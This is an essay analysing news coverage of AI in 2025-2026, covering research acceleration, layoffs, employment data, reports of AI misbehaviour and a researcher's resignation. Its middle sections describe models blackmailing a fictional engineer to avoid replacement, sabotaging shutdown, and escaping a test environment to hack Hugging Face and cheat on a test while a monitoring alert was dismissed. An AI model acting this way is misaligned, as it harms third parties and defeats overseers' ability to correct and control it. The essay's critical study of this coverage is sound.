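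On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This does not necessarily contradict the October findings. The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which would include any laboratory's use of coding assistants. As research gets harder, laboratories might need such help just to maintain their earlier pace. More frequent releases don't prove faster progress either, since a company can spread the same improvement over more models.

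OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46 percent figure doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI could do alone.

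The technology site TechRadar gave its article on these figures several headlines, because publishers often write separate ones for search engines, social media and news apps. On social media, the headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) continues "but stumble on core software engineering". The description beneath it turns the 25 percent success rate into a 75 percent failure rate, much like the switch from lives saved to deaths in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. The browser title says that agents "now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help" and that top researchers spend $23,000 a day, almost ten times the median researcher's spending. A third version includes OpenAI's statement that people are still central to AI development. A reader who sees only one of these might conclude that AI is taking over research or that it can barely program.

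By February 2026 the website of Coast FM, a British radio station, was carrying an article titled *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. Some of its evidence was weak, such as a METR researcher's note to old college friends predicting that things would get "totally insane and chaotic". But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. Once models complete nearly every task in a test, their scores can't rise much further, so a flat line on a chart may mean that the test is too easy.

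### How layoffs became AI stories

Reporters can seldom observe why a company cuts jobs, so they rely on what its executives tell staff, investors and interviewers. Those executives have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Shareholders would rather hear that AI is making a company more efficient than that it hired too many people or that sales are weak. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. The share price jumped by about a fifth. Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people in 2019, so some of the cuts may have been a correction for earlier overhiring.

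In October 2025, Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in a memo that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet, and many headlines linked the cuts to AI. But within days, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed layers of management that had built up as the company grew.

Company statements also reach the news as statistics. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, counts announced job cuts in the United States each month and sorts them by the reason employers give. It counted about 1.2 million cuts in 2025, and employers attributed about 55,000 of them, less than 5 percent, to AI. American employers lay off or discharge about 20 million people in an ordinary year. The AI figure could be too low as well as too high, since a company that fears bad publicity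 can call its cuts a reorganisation. New York State added a checkbox about automation to the form on which employers must report mass layoffs, and no employer ticked it in the first months.

*Perceptions of AI*, a report by Sanchis (2026) for the communications firm CARMA, found that chief executives made up 30 percent of the people commenting on AI in its sample of coverage from the first half of 2026. Other senior executives made up 25 percent, and unions 1 percent. When covering layoffs, journalists repeated the executives' reason for the cuts but often did not share their enthusiasm. About 11 percent of the coverage of chief executives and AI appeared in the context of layoffs, and 52 percent of those articles were negative in tone, while 18 percent were positive.

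### What the employment figures showed

American unemployment was 4.2 percent when Amodei made his forecast and 4.3 percent in January 2026. But hiring was very weak, and employers added fewer than 200,000 jobs in all of 2025, according to revised figures. Tariffs, high interest rates and lower immigration also affected the labour market that year.

Two studies from 2025 produced headlines that seemed to contradict each other. In August economists at Stanford used payroll records to compare young workers in different occupations. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had not suffered a similar fall. In October researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported no discernible disruption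 of the labour market as a whole. They measured how far the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_{i,t} - s_{i,0}|$$

where $s_{i,0}$ is occupation $i$'s share of all workers at the start and $s_{i,t}$ is its share later. $D$ is the fraction of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. It had risen only slightly faster than when the internet was spreading.

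Both findings can be right, because the young workers are such a small group. If the most exposed occupations employ a fifth of all workers, and 8 percent of those workers are aged 22 to 25, a 13 percent fall removes

$$0.20 \times 0.08 \times 0.13 \approx 0.2\%$$

of the country's jobs. Nobody would notice that in a national total, though a new graduate in computer science certainly might. It is the same problem that a congressman described in 1961 as "the worker who is not hired". The Stanford result doesn't prove that AI was responsible, since technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. But it supported worried headlines about first jobs much better than headlines about mass unemployment.

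Productivity figures offer an indirect check on job losses by late 2026. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If employers had replaced ten million of about 160 million workers with software and produced as much as before, output per worker would have risen by nearly 7 percent. Nothing on that scale had happened. *AI 2027*, whose chapter for late 2026 is titled "AI Takes Some Jobs", was closer to the evidence than the prediction of a "bloodbath". However, Amodei's prediction runs to 2030, and models have improved greatly since he made it and can now finish a day's programming unaided.

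### Two counts of the coverage

Researchers have begun to measure the tone and subjects of this newer coverage. Lee and Park analysed articles from *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* in *Framing Generative AI* (*Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, January 2026). Effects on society and the economy came up most often, ahead of cultural and political ones. The newspapers assigned responsibility for causing or solving ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. "Economic impact" covers both job losses and higher profits, so the ranking does not show which of the two story lines was more common.

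CARMA's much broader report covers 6,006 articles published by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Positive coverage fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent, and negative coverage more than doubled, from 13 to 28 percent. Two-thirds of mentions of opportunities or risks were still about opportunities, down from 72 percent. Sanchis found less interest in companies' announcements that they were adopting AI and more scrutiny of whether the investment had paid off, roughly the question the 95 percent study had raised.

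CARMA advises companies on their reputations, and the report ends with eight recommendations for public relations staff. It contains no coding rules or scores for agreement between coders, so nobody outside the firm can tell how CARMA decided that an article was negative. The report gives two sets of figures for the rise in public trust in AI, from 26 to 30 percent on one page and from 28 to 33 percent on another. It also says 63 percent of respondents under 20 named job losses as AI's "greatest risk", although the question let them choose as many serious risks as they liked.

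Job losses were also the most common reason for distrust in the articles, at 20 percent, just ahead of misinformation and cybercrime. In the three American dailies that Vicsek and colleagues had studied four years earlier, hardly any articles mentioned mass job losses. The samples and methods are too different to calculate a rate of growth, but jobs had clearly gone from a minor topic in AI coverage to a central one. Fears about control had become less prominent. AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight was the leading risk in CARMA's 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance all overtook it in the first half of 2026.

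## Reports of AI systems deceiving and escaping, 2025 to August 2026

Several of the best-known stories of 2025 about AI acting beyond human oversight came from safety tests. Before releasing a model, AI companies try to provoke its worst behaviour, and some publish what they find in a long document called a system card. The card usually comes out on launch day, so reporters have to find the news in it within hours.

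### The blackmailed engineer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one group of tests, researchers had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

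According to Anthropic, the researchers designed the scenario so that the model could only attempt blackmail or accept its replacement. When it had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The researchers found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and thought the behaviour did not carry over to ordinary use.

BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* were early versions of the story. At the end of June, Fortune (2025) published one by the news agency AFP. In November the CBS television programme *60 Minutes* covered a later variant of the test, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* is the written version. They gave their audiences different amounts of what Anthropic had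 disclosed:

| Version | Was the setting invented? | How often did it happen? | What could the model do? | Was anyone harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card | Yes | 84% of runs | Blackmail or accept replacement | Not mentioned |
| BBC | Yes | "Often" | The same two options | Not mentioned |
| Fox Business | Yes | 84% | The same two options, late in the article | Not mentioned |
| AFP, in Fortune | Mentions "extreme scenarios", but not that the engineer was fictional | No figure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
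| CBS News | Yes | No figure | "Few options" | Not mentioned |

AFP's article, which Fortune published with a headline mentioning "stress-testing scenarios", reported that the model had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". It never explained that the engineer was fictional, which would have let readers work out that nobody was harmed. Nine days earlier, Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic misalignment*, had stated that "no real people were involved or harmed". Fortune (2025) had itself called the test "highly engineered" a week before it published AFP's article.

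Some headlines were less careful than the articles. The BBC's headline does not mention a test, although its reporter explained the set-up well. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) makes the test setting clear with the words "in simulations".

The BBC also quoted Anthropic's remark that extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", which seems to contradict a rate of 84 percent. The two fit together because the rate applies only to one artificial situation:

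$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{situation})$$

The researchers measured the first factor on the right, but nobody knows the second. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a model each week, and one in a hundred million puts it in a similar position. At the measured rate, those ten conversations would lead to about eight blackmail attempts a week. An editor could fairly call this extremely rare, but it would still harm the people targeted.

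For the follow-up, Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several companies and described how they had closed off alternatives to blackmail, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. CBS reported that almost all of the popular models from other companies had "also resorted to blackmail", which is true but omits this range. It also reported that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when Anthropic retested it after making changes.

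Coverage like this gives companies a reason to publish less. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) described a backlash against Anthropic on social media, where some people said the results made them distrust the company. OpenAI had just released a model with no system card, and Google had published the card for one of its own models weeks late. Goldman wanted companies to disclose more, and reporters to stop turning every safety finding into "a salacious headline about AI gone rogue".

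### Models that resisted shutdown

The same week, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged its own shutdown. Palisade's researchers had asked models to solve simple math problems, warned them that the computer would switch itself off partway through, and told them to allow it. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown and kept working. Without the instruction to allow the shutdown, it did so in 79 of 100.

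This test was also artificial and harmed nobody, but unlike in the blackmail scenario, the model could always choose to obey, which makes even 7 percent notable. Goldman asked for more context but quoted Palisade's announcement without either figure. In June, *The Wall Street Journal* published an essay by the technology executive Judd Rosenblatt, headlined "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control", which gave both figures, the larger one first.

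Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, soon suggested a less dramatic explanation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they stated that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions and found that some models still resisted in some runs. In October *The Guardian* reported this under the headline "AI models may be developing their own 'survival drive', researchers say". The word "may" was necessary, but a model that puts finishing its task above obeying an order is a real problem for anybody who needs to switch it off, whether or not it has anything like a drive to survive.

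### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a public discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, though people could watch. Within days it displayed a count of about 1.5 million agents. Its posts alarmed readers. Some announced a religion, Crustafarianism, while others complained about humans or proposed private places to talk. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. *Forbes* reported that AI agents had created their own religion.

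The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to outsiders, and that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, or some 88 each. The site had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI system, and owners could tell their agents what to write. A person posing as a bot had written one of the posts that Karpathy shared, a call for spaces where humans couldn't listen. By 6 February, *MIT Technology Review* was calling the site "peak AI theater".

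Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, later tried to separate people from machines by their timing. An agent running by itself checked the site at regular intervals, whereas a person who stepped in broke the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average gap between an account's posts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account that posts after 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 hours has a value of about 0.03. One that posts after 0.2, 9, 1 and 6 hours has a value of about 1. Li traced six of the phenomena that had spread most widely, and none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement, one gave mixed signals, and two had posted too little to classify.

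The method can't detect an owner who wrote instructions in advance and then left the agent alone, so it may understate the human role. It may also overstate that role, because a software fault can make an agent's timing irregular too. The early stories presented the posts as evidence of what AI agents do among themselves before anybody had established that AI agents had thought of them. The best-documented danger on Moltbook was its open database, which exposed thousands of people's email addresses.

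### Two models leave a test, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI's staff had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

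The explanation resembles the 2023 story of the drone that attacked its operator to score more points. The drone attack never happened, but both companies confirmed that this event did.

Headlines differed mainly in how much independence they attributed to the models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was the plainest, although OpenAI had described a combination of models rather than one. ABC News, in the headline of *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), also reported that the models had "launched their own hack". Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, wrote for the Associated Press that such events had once happened only in science fiction. They also quoted Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who saw the attack as part of a long history of people creating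 cyberattacks, and they noted that OpenAI's staff had turned safeguards off.

The phrase "broke free from human control" is accurate only for a limited period. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. Nobody was directing them during that week. But Hugging Face's staff stopped the activity on their own systems, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype, so people could still stop the models. OpenAI also describes the models acting on other companies' computers, but not copying themselves there.

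As more facts came out, reporters shifted their attention from the models to OpenAI. On 10 August The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) still had a runaway headline, but it opened with OpenAI's staff, who had not noticed for weeks that the models were cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered OpenAI's own technical report. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call had decided they didn't need to stop the test. At the end of September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) traced the failure back further, to warnings that two employees had emailed to executives months earlier. In Entman's terms, the reports still defined the problem the same way but now attributed it to hurried managers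 instead of disobedient machines.

### The letter of 28 July

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that a day later there were 1,224 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

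The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not yet ask anybody to do so. Reporters mostly kept this distinction, which many had missed in 2023 when covering the request to pause the largest training runs. The Next Web made it in its headline, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text didn't call for a stop or a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories "don't want a pause".

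Fortune described the letter as coming "in the wake of" the breach. It did come afterward, but whether the breach led to it is less clear. The letter opens by discussing companies that believe they could be close to automating AI research, which had been a concern since well before July. The breach probably brought the letter more news coverage and may have persuaded some people to sign. Employees later issued blunter warnings.

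### From a staged test to an incident

When Anthropic described the blackmail test, it held nearly all the evidence. Reporters could question the design, but they had no victim to interview and no second account to compare with Anthropic's. The July incident left records in several places. Hugging Face's engineers counted about 17,600 automated actions, and the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. In Congress, Rep. Casar's office released an oversight letter that set out the timeline and asked about other cases. In one, from Britain's AI Security Institute, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice dealt with real outside accounts during a test without permission, although the task did not require it.

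With that material, reporters could ask who knew what and when, as they would after a train crash. They could also judge the models by OpenAI's own published safety framework. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have crossed into a level of risk defined in that framework, a claim that people could check against the document.

The incident, however, did not provide the figures that a repeatable test does. Anthropic could run its scenario a hundred times, remove the threat of replacement and run it again. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face once, and the company did not say how many similar tests had ended without trouble, so nobody can calculate how often such tests lead to a break-in. Basic facts can also take longer to settle. The Decoder reported that the campaign lasted two and a half days, while Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain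 English*, reported about four and a half.

The July incident rules out the reassurance that models misbehave only against simulated targets. In June 2025 Anthropic could write that it knew of no case in which models had turned on their operators in real use. The models in the July incident were also being tested, with an artificial task and weakened safeguards, but they broke into a real company.

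### "Wanted", "lied" and "escaped"

Nearly every version of these stories describes AI in words that people normally use for each other. Some writers went well beyond the evidence by attributing worry or courage to Claude, though Anthropic had tested for neither. The Free Press Journal's *In Blackmail Mode, AI Threatens Engineers To Reveal Their 'Affairs'* told Indian readers that Claude had "fought back" and was perhaps "worried and insecure". Fox Business began its otherwise thorough article by calling the model unafraid to use blackmail.

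The case for describing AI in human terms is mainly practical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to treat a machine as having beliefs and desires whenever this predicts its behavior. A chess player facing a computer does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuits. In July, anyone who had assumed that OpenAI's models "wanted" the test answers could have guessed that the models might look for them outside the test. A description in terms of weights and probabilities would be longer and would not have helped anyone predict this.

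Neutral words can also mislead. "Malfunction" suggests a random fault, but the models took thousands of steps that all served one goal. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made a similar point to AFP about models' false statements. He distinguished them from hallucinations, which are ordinary errors, and described "a very strategic kind of deception".

Critics object that such words imply motives that no test has shown. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of those researchers had become attached to their animals and mistook what was largely imitation and prompting for sentences. Like the ape research, Summerfield and his colleagues found, some AI studies relied on striking anecdotes, had too few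 control conditions and used vocabulary that assumed what the researchers needed to prove. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight for their lives, so a model that writes a threatening email may be continuing a familiar plot.

Dubach also objected to "rogue", in his case because he wanted to distinguish between what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. The word implies acting against orders. OpenAI's staff had told the models to attack computer systems and had weakened their tendency to refuse, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. "Rogue" therefore has some basis, but as Ball complained, it draws attention away from OpenAI.

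Experiments can settle part of this dispute, because if a motive causes a behaviour, removing the motive should change the behaviour. Anthropic tested this in its follow-up. When the models' goals matched the company's and the emails assured them that nobody would replace them, they showed none of the harmful behaviour. A threat of replacement could trigger it even without a conflict over goals. That gives some support to the phrase "blackmailed the engineer to avoid replacement". It doesn't support the idea of a lasting wish to survive, since the researchers found no such goal across Claude's behaviour in other settings. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result on shutdown doesn't support that idea either.

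To write that a model "lied", a reporter needs evidence that it had the correct information when it gave a false answer, since the answer could otherwise be a mistake. Researchers sometimes have this evidence because many models write out their reasoning before they reply, but Anthropic found that this reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer.

"Escaped" is literally correct for what happened in July, since the models left an environment that their makers had closed. But the word also suggests that the models wanted to be free, and the evidence is against that. OpenAI's investigators described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow test goal, though that is also a human term. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* used "escaped" too, but said the models did it "to try to cheat on a test".

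## The Coxon resignation and its coverage, September to December 2026

In the first week of September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, politicians and AI companies were warning about a loss of control. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The same day, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, gave a similar but blunter warning, which spread much further.

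### 8 to 14 September

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes earlier, so he had probably agreed the timing with the newspaper.

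Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press admitted their fear in private. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but carried on because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

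By the next morning some of his former colleagues had publicly agreed with him. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quoted the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend): "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

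Coxon gave a series of interviews, including one to Anderson Cooper on CNN. On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to "pace the frontier", and on Sunday he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". They disagreed mainly about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary halt might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By Monday the volume of coverage was itself the subject of a Fox News article, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), which also reported that the White House questioned the motives behind the warnings.

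### How five news organisations told the story

The *Journal*'s story, by Amrith Ramkumar, also appeared in English on the Greek news site To Vima. The Associated Press sent out a short report and a longer one. PBS published the short one online as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and *Fortune* published the longer one as *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). On television, PBS News Hour interviewed Ramkumar for *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), and CBS News broadcast a report that it posted online as *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*. Axios published several articles, of which *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* had the starkest headline.

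| Report | Led with | Quoted | How might extinction happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, in To Vima | A researcher leaving the industry for fear that companies won't be able to control what they build | Coxon, Pachocki, OpenAI's Sam Altman | AI improves itself until it can refuse commands |
| AP, by Huamani | A resignation over irresponsible development | Coxon's posts; Sanders and a UN official in the longer version | Not explained |
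| Axios | Three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans this decade | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | AI improves itself and becomes harder to control |
| PBS News Hour | Concern erupting across the tech world | Coxon's posts, Ramkumar | AI improves itself, rejects commands, directs drones or robots and decides it doesn't need people |
| CBS News, online summary | The claim that AI "could kill us all" | Coxon | Not explained |

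PBS explained the most, in a seven-minute segment. Its presenter, Geoff Bennett, made clear that nobody was talking about a murderous chatbot, and Ramkumar stressed how uncertain the later steps were. But the claim depends on several separate assumptions, that an AI system would improve itself quickly, end up with goals that conflict with people's, gain control of enough machinery and defeat every attempt to stop it. Ramkumar gave evidence related to only some of these, mainly the recent break-ins. He was the journalist who had broken the story and the only guest, so viewers did not hear from a scientist who could assess the claim.

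Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Unlike the other reports, a separate Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), mentioned the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

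Journalists also blurred whose forecast they were reporting. Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade described what developers believe. CBS's headline kept "could kill us all" but dropped "believe", which made the forecast Coxon's own. A claim about what developers believe is easier to check than the forecast itself, and the replies from Hubinger and Marks confirm it for at least some senior staff. People outside Anthropic hold such beliefs too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question specified a loss of control. The survey shows that the fear was common before Coxon resigned, but not that it is correct.

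Bennett attributed Hubinger's estimate of roughly 10 percent to Coxon. Axios wrote that all three researchers were warning about "this decade", although Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. The difference matters. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean a chance by the end of 2030, 4.3 years away, of about

$$1 - 0.9^{4.3/10} \approx 4\%$$

Hubinger gave no estimate for 2030, and this figure can't be treated as his because he said "greater than" 10 percent and may not think the risk is constant.

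*Fortune*'s headline on the AP report said that Coxon had quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". He had spent most of those years at OpenAI. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast competitors. He worried that it would have to cut corners later.

The AP never named Hubinger or mentioned his estimate. Its short report did not mention that colleagues agreed with Coxon, and its longer one did so in a single sentence. Readers who saw only the AP's coverage could have taken Coxon for a lone dissenter, while Axios's readers learned that the person in charge of alignment research shared his fear.

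### What 169 million views measure

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026) compared the reach of Coxon's post with that of earlier resignation posts. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. By 13 September, paddo had counted 169 million views for Coxon's post, 28 times Leike's total.

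Views are a poor measure of readers. X adds one each time the post appears on a screen, including when the same person scrolls past it again, and it doesn't check whether anybody reads it. The number of people is therefore

$$\text{people} = \frac{\text{views}}{\text{average views per person}}$$

The post's 169 million views would represent about 42 million people if each person saw it four times. But the AP reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg wrote of more than 100 million accounts. Bennett correctly counted views, saying that people had seen the post more than 70 million times.

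The gap is smaller when measured by reposts, which at least require a deliberate action. Users reposted Coxon's first message 164,000 times and Sharma's about 5,000 times, a ratio of 33 to 1 instead of 169 to 1. The true gap may be smaller still, because Sharma's figures cover only 48 hours and Coxon's cover nearly five days. However, none of these numbers includes people who heard about Coxon from a newspaper, a television programme or the singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

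The earlier messages were also less similar to Coxon's than the comparison implies, because neither told readers as plainly that AI might soon kill them. Lichtenberg called Leike's post "nearly identical", but in the sentence he quoted from it, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported that Sharma warned of peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

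### Why this warning spread

Writers explaining the political response pointed to the support from Coxon's colleagues, the July break-in and public anger about data centres. But senior figures such as Amodei and Pachocki had also signed the July open letter from AI companies' employees, which came out after both the break-in and the turn in opinion against data centres. The letter made news but did not set off a political response on the same scale, so the three conditions together were not enough.

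The letter did have less to excite readers than Coxon's thread. Its signatories kept their jobs and asked for tools that might slow development later. Ramkumar thought Coxon got attention largely because he was quitting the industry and gave dates in the near future. Coxon had told him that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

paddo attributed the reach mainly to the colleagues. Earlier resignations had mostly met with silence from the company, whereas this time a senior scientist confirmed the claim and attached a number to it. That probably made the story bigger, because a reporter could no longer present it as one man's opinion. It can't explain the start. The *Journal* had decided to publish before anybody agreed, and the AP's short report travelled without the colleagues. An hour-by-hour record of views before and after Hubinger's reply would show how much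 difference he made.

The break-in gave people a concrete example of AI systems doing something harmful that nobody had asked for. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggested this as one reason the warning reached people who had ignored earlier ones. By September there were several such cases. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister the day before Coxon resigned, listed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. The timing is consistent with Forlini's explanation, since Leike and Sharma had both posted before July. But Coxon's post came seven weeks after the disclosure, so the break-in may have made people more receptive to warnings without determining which one would spread.

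Lichtenberg preferred the data-centre explanation. Polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a more recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov found that at least 71 percent opposed having one in their own area. Leike posted before this shift in opinion, Sharma during it and Coxon after it.

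Three posts are too few to establish a pattern, especially when so much else changed between them. On 3 November American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The news site Capital B found opponents citing utility bills, water use and air pollution, but these concerns are not reasons to believe that AI could cause human extinction. Opposition to data centres may explain the politicians' response better than the readers', because senators who had watched voters turn against the industry had less to lose by criticising it.

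Lichtenberg also considered an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. A vivid warning comes to mind easily and so seems more likely. People also take the number of others who repeat it as evidence, or go along because openly doubting it would look careless. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, because none of this depends on whether the warning is true.

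The danger in a cascade is that people count copies as independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that AI poses a serious threat of extinction, which is odds of 1 to 19. She also thinks an informed insider is twice as likely to give a warning if the threat is real. After $n$ independent warnings her odds should be

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 2^n$$

Three independent warnings would raise her estimate to about 30 percent. If the second and third insiders were only repeating the first, her estimate should rise to less than 10 percent.

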